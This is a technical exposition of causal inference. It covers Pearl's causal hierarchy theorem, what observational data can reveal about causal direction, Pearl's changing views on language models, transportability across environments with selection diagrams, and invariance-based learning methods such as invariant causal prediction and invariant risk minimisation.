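Pearl's three levels of causal question are association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues define a formal language for each. The language of association uses only the probabilities of recorded events, such as P(Y = 1). The language of intervention adds probabilities such as P(Y = 1 | do(x)). The language of counterfactuals adds joint probabilities across different interventions, such as the probability that a patient would recover if treated and would die if untreated.

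Suppose M is the true model. A higher level collapses to a lower one, relative to M, if every SCM with the same recorded variables that agrees with M on all lower-level statements also agrees with M on all higher-level statements. If intervention collapsed to association, we could work out every causal effect from correlations.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of SCMs for which any such collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. It covers acyclic models whose recorded variables take finitely many values, and it treats models that agree at all three levels as one. Each distinct model is then a point in a finite-dimensional space, where Lebesgue measure is ordinary volume. A set of measure zero can still contain many points, just as a line drawn on a square contains many points but has no area. If an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space, the probability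 of a collapse is zero.

One of the proof's two parts shows a stronger result, that the collapse between intervention and association never happens. If the true model contains causal effects, we can build a rival in which a single hidden variable sets all the recorded variables, with the same frequencies as in the true model. In the rival, intervening on one recorded variable never changes another. Model B is such a rival to model A.

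Even if a treatment has no effect, a model in which it has one can fit the observational data equally well. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coins, one deciding treatment and the other recovery, so treatment has no effect. In a rival model, patients are treated if the coins match, and they recover if U₁ = 1 or if they are treated and U₂ = 1. Under both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery makes up a quarter of the records. But under the rival model, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

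The other part of the proof, on experiments and counterfactuals, alters the noise slightly so that every experiment gives the same results but some joint probabilities across interventions change. A simple case again has two coins, with U₁ deciding treatment. In the first model, recovery is Y = U₂ whether or not the patient is treated. In the second, Y = U₂ for treated patients and 1 − U₂ for untreated ones. The recovery rate in a randomised trial would be one half in both arms under either model. Yet without the treatment, a treated patient who died would still have died under the first model but would have survived under the second. There are exceptions where a trial also establishes what would have happened to each patient, such as when a treatment always cures a disease from which nobody otherwise recovers.

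Cartwright summarises the general lesson as "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues note that unlimited computing time, memory and data would not help someone answer a question if all their information is at a lower level. The theorem guarantees only that some higher-level questions remain open if we assume nothing about the mechanisms. An analyst who can defend a graph may still be able to answer the question at hand, as in the front-door example, where the formula required no record of severity.

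### Which arrows the records can orient

Observational data can still narrow down the graph. Suppose for now that no two variables have a hidden common cause. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if d-separation implies the same independences in both, and no test of independence can tell such graphs apart.

Suppose X is a fair coin, Z copies X with a 10% error rate, and Y copies Z with a 10% error rate, giving the chain X → Z → Y. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the chain is reversed, so that Y is the fair coin, Z copies Y and X copies Z, the data have the same distribution, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y equals 1 at 0.5. The fork X ← Z → Y also fits the data. All three graphs imply only one independence, which is that X and Y are independent given Z.

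In the collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent until we condition on Z. No other orientation of these two arrows produces that pattern, so the data can orient both. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two causes are not directly connected. Finding one collider can also determine the direction of other arrows. If another variable W is connected only to Z, the arrow must run from Z to W, because an arrow from W to Z would create new colliders that we could detect in the data.

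In the hospital example, severity, treatment and recovery are all directly connected. The graph therefore implies no independence, and the records fit all six acyclic ways of directing the three arrows. If Z were instead a complication caused by the treatment (X → Z), nothing would confound treatment and recovery, and the effect would be the difference in recovery rates, 0.58 with treatment against 0.72 without. The same 1,000 records are thus compatible with either a benefit of ten percentage points or a harm of fourteen. We can choose between them only because we know that severity preceded treatment.

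Inferring a graph from independences also requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from an exact cancellation. The rival model with matching coins violates this assumption, since treatment affects recovery in that model but the two are independent in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues say that with faithfulness, researchers can often discover fragments of the graph from observational data. Exact cancellations are rare, but near-cancellations can look the same in a sample of ordinary size. Hidden common causes add another difficulty, because the data for two correlated variables cannot distinguish X → Y from X ← Y or from a hidden common cause.

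### What adds information

Restricting the form of the mechanisms can orient more arrows. Suppose an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Let X and N be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y = X + N. The spread of Y is the same whether X is 0 or 1, as the assumption requires. The assumption fails with Y as the cause and X as the effect, because X must be 0 when Y = 0 but can be 0 or 1 when Y = 1, so its spread depends on Y. If the additive-noise assumption is right and there is no hidden common cause, the arrow must run from X to Y.

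This asymmetry disappears when the relationship is linear and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian (bell-curve distributed), because the same kind of equation fits equally well in both directions. Methods for linear systems therefore rely on non-Gaussian noise. The conclusion depends on the assumed form of the equation. Without that assumption, we could generate the same records from Y → X by making X equal to 0 when Y = 0, a coin flip when Y = 1, and 1 when Y = 2.

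Data from several environments can also help to determine the direction of causation. Suppose Y agrees with X 90% of the time, whatever the value of X, and X equals 1 in half the cases at one site and in 80% of cases at another. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 at both sites, but P(X = 1 | Y = 1) rises from 0.90 to 0.97. If X causes Y, a change in one mechanism, the distribution of X, explains the difference between the sites. If Y causes X, both mechanisms must have changed, and in a way that left P(Y | X) the same. An investigator who assumes that environments differ in only a few mechanisms will prefer the arrow from X to Y.

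Experiments need fewer assumptions. In the coin example, one trial in which somebody sets X to 1 and sees Y = 0 rules out model A. If ten such trials all give Y = 1, model B remains possible, but the probability of that result under model B is only 1 in 1,024.

A learner can benefit from an experiment without performing it. Suppose an accurate laboratory notebook records that somebody set X to 1 forty times and Y was 1 every time. If model B were true, the notebook would record Y = 1 about twenty times. A system trained only to predict the next word of such notebooks would therefore receive different text depending on which model was true, although the observational data on X and Y would be identical.

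### Pearl's 2018 argument

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argued that the hierarchy places severe limits on machine learning. Training adjusts a system's parameters to fit a stream of data, and data about associations cannot determine the effects of interventions. For example, a shop cannot learn from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers may react differently than they did when the price rose before. Pearl added that a system stays at the level of association whatever property of the observed data it is trained to optimise, if it does so "while making no reference to the world outside the data". In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called the achievements of deep learning "just fitting a curve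 to data".

Pearl drew the same conclusion about distribution shift. He wrote that a machine trained in one environment cannot be expected to work in another unless someone can specify which mechanisms changed, and that associations alone cannot identify them.

The argument is sound for a system trained on observational records with no assumptions about the mechanisms, and the causal hierarchy theorem later made it precise. The theorem does not support the much stronger claim, which people sometimes draw from it, that no passively trained network can get beyond association. Passive data are data that the learner did not gather by acting, and they may record other people's interventions. A network trained by ERM on the records of the second hospital, which assigned treatment by coin flip, would learn the treatment's effect by prediction alone, though someone would still have to know that the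 assignment was random to be sure that the network had learned the effect.

Text contains useful material besides reports of experiments. A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that training data can include what agents knew, what they decided and what happened next. Such accounts are not automatically as good as experiments. The first hospital's records also listed doctors' decisions and their results, yet a helpful treatment looked harmful to anyone who ignored severity. An account that includes the doctor's reasons is more useful because it may mention the confounder.

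None of this guarantees that a network will extract the causal information in its data or apply it to an intervention that nobody has described. Researchers have tested whether networks do this by training them on descriptions of interventions.

### Pearl on language models

Pearl changed his view after the release of ChatGPT. In the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) reports that Pearl had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. Pearl said that the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

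In his test question about a firing squad, a captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. ChatGPT was asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. It began by warning that shooting people is dangerous, then answered that the prisoner could still have died. After further prompting, it correctly explained that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him. Pearl nevertheless told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. This observation concerns one system in 2023 and does not follow from the hierarchy theorem.

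In the same interview Pearl placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from play that one move works better than another, but he said it could infer nothing about a third move it had not tried. This is too strong as a description of chess programs, which evaluate unfamiliar moves by generalising from similar positions, but it is correct if we assume nothing about how the untried action relates to those already tried.

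In 2024 the podcast host Alex Molak asked Pearl about the distinction between passive and observational data, which Molak credited to Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind. According to Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, Pearl agreed that the hierarchy does not constrain language models, because they can copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text. Pearl distinguished this copying from learning a model of the world from data. He said the copying produced a "salad of rumors" about causal models, and that he did not know how it worked.

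Pearl sounded more negative in January 2026, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. He said that language models face mathematical limitations that are "not crossable by scaling up", and that they summarise world models written by people instead of discovering them from data. Harris asked whether developers could put the raw hospital data in as well. Pearl replied that the causal hierarchy would then apply, since nobody can get causation from correlation.

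That answer is right about raw observational records. If no doctor has ever tested a treatment or described how it works, a larger model trained on the same records has no more evidence about the treatment's effect than a smaller one. But Pearl's remark about scaling doesn't apply to text, because, as he pointed out in 2023, additional text may report additional experiments.

*Causal Parrots* denies that language models can be causal. To explain why they still answer some causal questions correctly, it introduces the "meta SCM", an SCM whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs. One such variable might record whether a text states that smoking causes cancer. The paper conjectures that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they have learned correlations between such facts. If so, they should do worse on causal systems that no text describes, even when the prompt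 supplies all the information needed for the answer.

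## Describing a change of distribution as an intervention

An effect estimated correctly in one environment may be wrong for another. A randomised trial in Los Angeles can establish what a treatment does for people there, but officials in New York, where the population is older, need to know what it would do for their residents. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the problem of carrying results from one environment to another transportability. They treat each difference between two environments as a change to one or more mechanisms of an SCM. Moving from one environment to the other is then like a soft intervention, and researchers can use the do-calculus to work out which results carry over.

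In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) use soft interventions that randomly replace some of a variable's values with others. They prove that such an intervention can turn any conditional distribution of a discrete variable into any other. We may not be able to tell from the data which intervention took place, because different interventions can produce the same distribution. For example, if a fair coin starts to show heads three quarters of the time, somebody may be turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads.

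### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is the causal graph of two environments, the source and the target, with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between them. An arrow S → V means that the function for V, or the distribution of its noise, may not be the same in both. The node S works as a switch. Setting it to s\* gives the target's distribution, which we write with an asterisk:

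P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s\*).

If no S node points to recovery, the analyst assumes that patients with the same severity and treatment recover equally often in both places. A cautious analyst could add an S node to every variable, but then nothing learned in the source would apply to the target.

### The transport formula

Suppose researchers can run experiments in the source but can only observe the target. An effect is transportable if they can compute its value in the target from the source's experiments and records together with the target's records, whatever the unknown mechanisms are. To check this, they write the effect conditional on s\* and apply the do-calculus until no term contains both s\* and do. They can then estimate the terms that contain s\* from the target's records and the remaining terms from the source.

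If a third hospital differs from the first only in its mix of mild and severe cases, the selection diagram is the hospital graph with S → Z added.

1. P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) P(z | do(x), s\*), by ordinary probability.
2. P(y | do(x), z, s\*) = P(y | do(x), z), by rule 1. Without the arrows into X, the only path from S to Y is S → Z → Y, and Z blocks it.
3. P(z | do(x), s\*) = P(z | s\*) = P\*(z), by rule 3, because treatment does not affect severity.

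Together these give the basic transport formula,

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

If 90% of the third hospital's patients are severe cases, recovery there would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 with treatment and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44 without. To make this estimate, the third hospital only needs to count its severe cases. If it used the first hospital's figure of 0.70 instead, it would overestimate recovery under treatment by 16 percentage points.

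The right formula depends on where the difference between the environments arises. In the example of Los Angeles and New York, Z is age, and the formula above applies if the cities differ only in their age distributions. Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that nobody recorded age and that Z is language proficiency, which varies with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. If New Yorkers learn the language at a younger age and the age distributions are the same, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting it would be a mistake. Any data on treatment, outcome and proficiency that fit this story would also fit one in which proficiency directly affects treatment and outcome, so the data cannot determine which formula to use.

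A third formula applies when the treatment affects the outcome through Z. In the earlier fever example, the treatment works only by breaking the fever, and the probability of recovery is 0.74 if an intervention breaks the fever and 0.54 if it makes the fever persist. Suppose the fever breaks in 80% of treated patients at the source but only 50% at a new hospital, because patients there respond less to the drug. The weights are now P\*(z | x), the new hospital's rates among treated patients, and the probability of recovery under treatment is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.64. This calculation requires that treatment and fever have no hidden common cause.

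### Which distributions survive which shift

Machine learning researchers often classify shifts by which probabilities stay the same. Selection diagrams show which changes in the mechanisms produce each pattern.

| Shift | Selection diagram | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | S → X → Y | Y given X | X; X given Y |
| Label shift | S → Y → X | X given Y | Y; Y given X |
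| New treatment policy | Hospital graph with S → X | Z; Y given X and Z; the effect of do(x) on Y | X given Z; Y given X |
| New outcome mechanism | Hospital graph with S → Y | Z; X given Z | Y given X and Z; the effect of do(x) on Y |

In covariate shift, the inputs X cause the outcome Y and only the distribution of inputs changes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes this as two SCMs with the same mechanism for Y but different distributions for X. A predictor that has learned P(y | x) is still correct, although its average error may change because the mix of inputs is different.

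In label shift, the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease Y produces a positive test X. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. If half the population has the disease, 90% of those who test positive are ill. If a tenth has it, the figure is 50%, because 9% of the population are true positives and another 9% are false positives. The test's error rates are the same in both populations, but a predictor trained in the first would be badly overconfident in the second. Anyone who knows the new disease rate can correct the prediction with Bayes' rule.

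The second hospital, which assigned treatment by coin flip, has a new treatment policy. Pearl and Bareinboim show that S nodes pointing only to the treatment can be ignored when transporting its effect, because an intervention overrides the doctors' habits at either hospital. The predictor that used treatment alone was still wrong at the second hospital, because treatment is a collider between S and the unrecorded severity, and conditioning on it connects S to recovery. Both hospitals treat half their patients, so checking only this predictor's input would reveal no shift.

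If the outcome mechanism changes, the source's recovery rates no longer apply to the target, and the source's experiments do not help estimate the effect there. Researchers can still estimate it from the target's own records if those records include every confounder.

### A case where transport is impossible

Suppose the outcome mechanism may differ between the environments and a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome. The selection diagram has X → Y, a double-headed arrow between X and Y, and S → Y. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that the effect of X on Y is not transportable here. Their proof uses two models that give the same results for all the available data but different effects in the target.

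The same models can describe two drugs and two equally common types of patient. Doctors recognise each patient's type and always give the matching drug, but do not record the type. In the source, a patient has a complication exactly when the drug does not match. The records therefore show no complications, but a trial that gives everyone the first drug would cause them in half the patients. In the target, doctors also match drugs to types, but every patient has a complication.

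One explanation is that the mechanism has reversed in the target, so the matching drug now causes the complication. Giving everyone the first drug would then cause complications in half the patients. Another explanation is that all patients in the target have complications whichever drug they take. A trial in the target could distinguish between these explanations. The source's experiments cannot, because the mechanism has changed, and neither can the target's records, because nobody there ever receives the wrong drug.

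Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that returns a transport formula whenever one exists. If the algorithm fails, the diagram contains a version of the hedge with an S node pointing into it, and the effect is not transportable. They prove that the do-calculus is complete for this problem as well.

### Worst-case bounds

Even when the data and the diagram don't determine an exact answer, they may limit its range. If nobody has counted the severe cases at the third hospital, the recovery rate under treatment could be anywhere from 0.5 (if all cases are severe) to 0.9 (if all are mild). Jalaldoust and colleagues call the problem of finding such limits partial transportability. They use it mainly to find the highest error a classifier could have in a target domain where no data have been collected.

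Jalaldoust and colleagues search over sets of SCMs, one for each environment, that reproduce the source data and respect the selection diagram. There are infinitely many such models, but for discrete variables the search can be made finite. If X and Y are binary, Y can depend on X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to X or the opposite of X. A random choice among these four functions can therefore replace the noise in Y's mechanism. If two environments share the mechanism, the choice has the same probabilities in both. The highest target error among the models that satisfy all these constraints is the tightest possible bound. For larger problems, they represent each mechanism by a neural network and use the same network wherever environments share a mechanism.

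One simulation compared three classifiers for a binary outcome Y. The first used the ten direct causes of Y and a variable W that shared hidden noise with Y. Its error was at most 4% in either source environment, but 49% in a target environment where the mechanism of W had changed and about 90% in the worst target that the diagram allowed. The second, a causal predictor, used only the direct causes and had an error of 20% in every environment. The third used only an anti-causal feature, an effect of Y whose mechanism was the same in all environments. Its error was between 3% and 5% in the sources and the target. Using only causes therefore kept the error stable but higher than necessary, because the diagram also guaranteed that this effect of Y would remain informative.

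Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the bound to train classifiers. Their algorithm finds the target on which the current classifier does worst, generates data from that target, retrains the classifier to do well on all the data generated so far, and repeats. They tested it on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task was to tell whether the digit was at least five. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of images from one source and 80% from the other, but the relationship could differ in the target.

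The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ERM. It was 0.90 for group distributionally robust optimisation and 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation, which both use differences between training environments. Random guessing would give 0.5. The new algorithm achieved about 0.25, the best possible, but it was given a diagram in which colour was marked as unreliable. The other methods could not use that information, so Jalaldoust and colleagues say the results are not directly comparable. A classifier trained on grey versions of the images also achieved 0.25, which suggests that most of the gain came from knowing which mechanism would change.

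### What a selection diagram leaves out

Selection diagrams require the source and the target to have the same causal graph. Pearl and Bareinboim can relax this requirement slightly by starting from the target's graph, but not if two variables swap the roles of cause and effect, because the combined diagram would then contain a cycle. New variables are also a problem. Suppose a new hospital gives its patients an antibiotic that the first hospital never used. An analyst can treat this as a change in the mechanism of recovery and add the arrow S → Y, but can then no longer use the first hospital's recovery rates. No patient there took both drugs, so its records contain no evidence about the combination.

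Selection into the sample also needs separate treatment, because an S node is a cause of the variable it points to, whereas a person's inclusion in a sample is often an effect of that person's characteristics. In Berkson's paradox, for example, two diseases are correlated among a hospital's patients although the mechanism of neither disease has changed. Bareinboim and Pearl treat selection as a different problem, and researchers have developed other graphical methods for it.

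The most serious practical difficulty is that people often don't know which mechanisms have changed. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The developer knows that the difference changes how one symptom appears but is unsure about another. A predictor that uses only the causes of the cancer is safe. Adding the second symptom would improve the predictor if that symptom's mechanism is unchanged, but could make it worse otherwise.

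A few labelled cases from the target can help choose between such candidates. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that n target cases are enough to choose among k candidates if the others' errors exceed the best one's by at least roughly log(k)/n. This also requires plenty of source data and a limited shift in the inputs. If the gap is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the best candidate. For text and images, there may be no list of candidates, and Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that such data are hard to reason about in a causal framework.

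### Cartwright's objection

Nancy Cartwright doubts that causal relations are shared between places as often as people assume. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes her and her co-author Hardie as writing that "Causal principles are not universal". On their view, a successful trial shows that a policy was part of a causal principle that holds where the trial took place. Using the policy elsewhere requires evidence that a principle containing it holds there too.

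*Making your policy work for you* describes a policy of teaching mothers about nutrition so that their children would be better fed. The policy failed in Bangladesh, where men obtained the household's food and mothers-in-law often controlled its distribution. The paper suggests stating the causal principle more abstractly: better knowledge improves children's nutrition if it reaches the people who control the food and put the child's interests first.

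A selection diagram represents this with a variable Z for who controls the food and an S node pointing to it. The transport formula then weights the programme's effect in each type of household by how common that type is in Bangladesh. This answers the objection only if the original study included households where somebody other than the mother controlled the food. Otherwise P(y | do(x), z) is unknown for those households.

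Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton make a related criticism of transportability theory. Randomised trials are attractive because they do not require a complete causal model, but they lose this advantage when investigators need such a model to apply the results elsewhere. Pearl (2018) replies in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* that the new assumptions are easier to defend. Investigators may know nothing about why patients choose a treatment, but they know a good deal about how they recruited people for a trial, since they partly control it. He adds that, because of the completeness results, any other method must either make the assumptions that the theory shows to be necessary or replace them with different ones.

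Pearl is right that any method of applying results elsewhere needs assumptions of this kind. But his example concerns recruitment, which investigators can control. They cannot control how families in another country share food, and may find out only after the programme has failed.

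## Learning predictors that stay valid across environments

Drawing a selection diagram requires knowing which mechanisms may change. Data from several environments can supply some of that knowledge. If the relationship between a symptom and a disease has differed from hospital to hospital, it may well differ again at the next one. Several training methods therefore keep only the relationships that all the training environments share.

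### The invariance argument

Suppose environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the target Y, and Y shares no hidden cause with its causal parents. Then the mechanism that determines Y is the same in every environment, and so is P(Y | causal parents). Other inputs may predict Y well in training, but an intervention can change how they relate to Y.

Take a target with one cause and one effect, where X₁, N and M are independent and average zero:

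- X₁ has variance 1.
- Y = X₁ + N, where N has variance 1.
- X₂ = Y + M, where M has variance s².

With s² = 1 in training, least squares gives both inputs a weight of 1/2. Its predictions are off by (N − M)/2, giving a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor uses only X₁ and is off by N, giving a mean squared error of 1. If s² changes after training, the least-squares predictor's mean squared error becomes 1/4 + s²/4, while the causal predictor's stays at 1.

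| Test environment | Error with both inputs | Error with X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| s² = 1, as in training | 0.5 | 1 |
| s² = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| s² = 9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| X₂ = −Y + noise of variance 1 | 3.5 | 1 |

The causal predictor therefore wins only if s² rises above 3 or the mechanism of X₂ changes in some other drastic way.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that the causal predictor is the best choice in the worst case. Let S be a set of inputs for which P(Y | x_S) is the same in every training environment and in the test environment. Under the conditions above, the causal parents are such a set. The theorem states that the predictor E(Y | x_S) minimises

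sup_P E_P[(Y − f(X))²],

the largest mean squared error over all distributions P with this same P(Y | x_S), apart from a technical condition on densities. The linear version also assumes that Y is a weighted sum of the inputs in S plus noise, and that the noise is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution everywhere.

This holds because any environment can be paired with a second one where S and Y have the same joint distribution but the other inputs are pure noise. Those inputs carry no information about Y, so no rival predictor f can do better there than E(Y | x_S), whose error is the same in both environments. The worst-case error of f is therefore at least as large as that of E(Y | x_S).

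The proof assumes that this second environment is possible. If the mechanism of X₂ can never change, using X₂ is safe and ignoring it discards useful information. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) points out that earlier minimax results rely on being able to construct such unfavourable distributions. It finds that a subset of the stable inputs can be more robust than the full set.

Either predictor can have the lower average error. Suppose X₂ = gY + M, where M has variance 1 and each environment draws its own g, with mean 1 and variance v. The predictor trained at g = 1 has an average error of 0.5 + v/2, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, so the causal predictor is better only if v exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for least squares trained on pooled data. If g has mean zero, the average error of least squares is never lower than that of the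 invariant predictor. Otherwise, it is higher once g varies enough.

We can use training data to test whether P(Y | x_S) is the same across the training environments, but we have to assume that it will stay the same in a new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no non-trivial result about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of this kind.

### Invariant causal prediction

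If the causal parents give an invariant prediction, an analyst can look for them by testing which predictions are invariant. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Regress Y on every subset of the inputs.
2. Test whether each subset's coefficients and residuals have the same distribution in every environment, and discard the subset if the test rejects this at significance level α.
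3. Report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

Step 2 retains the set of true parents with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, any input common to all the retained subsets must be a true parent, so the method reports a false cause with probability at most α. The method can be used without knowing which variables the interventions changed, but it assumes that no intervention changed the mechanism of Y.

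In the two-input example, suppose X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, with s² = 1 in both.

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Residual variance 2 | Residual variance 5 | Discard |
| X₁ | Weight 1, residual variance 1 | The same | Keep |
| X₂ | Weight 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | Weight 5/6, residual variance 5/6 | Discard |
| Both | Weights 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | The same | Keep |

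Only X₁ belongs to both remaining subsets, so the method correctly reports it as the cause. If the environments differed only in s², Y would have the same distribution in both, so the method would not reject the empty set and would report no causes. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all of Y's parents if, for example, the data include a separate intervention on each variable other than Y that moves it away from its usual mean.

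They also tried the method on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. It predicted eight causal pairs that they could check against deletions held out of training, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. With a looser requirement on model fit, only 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

Which of the remaining subsets to choose depends on whether the goal is to find causes or to predict well. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data. In the table this is the subset with both inputs, which will predict badly if s² later rises. But if all the environments are identical, invariant causal prediction returns no causes, and so no inputs to predict with, while their method uses every input.

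### Invariant risk minimisation

Both methods need inputs that are meaningful variables. An image classifier receives pixels, and no fixed subset of pixels is the cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier w is optimal in every training environment:

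minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) for each environment e separately.

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e. For squared error, the condition means that E(Y | Φ(X) = h) is the same in every environment where the value h occurs.

This problem is hard to solve because checking the condition requires finding the best classifier for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a dummy number w = 1. It then minimises

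Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

If changing w slightly would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the predictor is penalised. In the two-input example, the predictor with weights of 1/2 has a derivative of (s² − 1)/2, which is 0 in an environment where s² = 1 but 1 where s² = 3. The causal predictor's derivative is 0 in both environments, so a large λ favours using X₁ alone.

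Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on images with a coloured-digits task they introduced, which Jalaldoust and colleagues later used. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, but it agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. ERM's accuracy was 87.4% on training images and 17.1% on test images. IRM's was 70.8% and 66.9%, and a classifier trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on test images.

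IRM came close to the grey classifier without using prior knowledge that colour was unreliable, but it needed environment labels for the images and careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that IRM's settings, including a penalty weight of about 91,000, came from a random search over 50 trials. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested the published IRM code on a different set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. IRM never beat ERM, although a classifier trained on grey images worked perfectly.

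Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expect ERM to do well on many tasks. When people label photographs, for example, the image causes the label, and P(label | image) is often stable. Arjovsky and colleagues see more use for invariance when the label is not based on the image, such as when a system predicts a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray.

### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many training environments IRM needs in one model. Each example has some invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and d environmental features, whose average values for a given label differ between environments. All the features are Gaussian. The learner has unlimited data from E environments, but receives only a mixture of the features, from which it could in principle recover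 each one. If the mixture is linear, then apart from degenerate cases, IRM's best solution is the ideal predictor, which uses only the invariant features, if and only if E > d.

With too few training environments, IRM can combine the environmental features into one number that looks invariant. The best coefficient on this number must be the same in every training environment, which gives one linear equation per environment. The combination has d adjustable weights, so a solution exists when there are at most d training environments. Using this number lowers the training error, so IRM selects a predictor that includes it over the ideal predictor. A new environment adds an equation that the combination generally does not satisfy, so the predictor can fail there.

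With 1,000 environmental features, the learner would need data from at least 1,001 environments. The coloured digits do not fit the Gaussian model, but by this count they are an unusually easy case, because they have only one such feature, colour, and two training environments.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and otherwise behaves like an ERM predictor. This difference barely changes the IRM penalty. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like an ERM predictor on almost every input, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from a small correction. This existence proof shows that a low IRM loss does not guarantee good performance in other environments, but it does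 not show that ordinary training would find such a predictor.

IRMv1 can also fail where the original form of IRM succeeds. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, while colour agreed 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but 10% in the test. With unlimited data, the test loss (half the mean squared error) was 0.18 for the original form and 0.28 for ERM, but 0.38 for the version with a single multiplier w. All three predictors still classified by shape, so they differed only in how confident their predictions were. The single-multiplier version fails because its derivative test checks only one number per environment, whereas true invariance requires E(Y | Φ(X) = h) to match across environments at every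 value h.

### Other penalties

Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation in 2020. Its usual form adds a penalty on the variance of the error across environments:

average of Rₑ + β × variance of Rₑ.

The idea is that differences between the training environments may grow larger in use. If a predictor's error is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, a further change of the same size and direction would raise it to 3. In the two-input example with a varying s², only a predictor that ignores X₂ has equal errors, so a heavy penalty on unequal errors selects X₁.

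Equal errors are the wrong goal if the noise in Y also varies. Suppose s² = 1 everywhere, but N has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in another. The causal predictor then has errors of 1 and 2. Predicting Y by X₂ alone gives an error of 1 in both, so a heavy penalty selects the effect X₂ over the cause X₁. IRM would keep X₁ here, because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to risk extrapolation and several similar methods.

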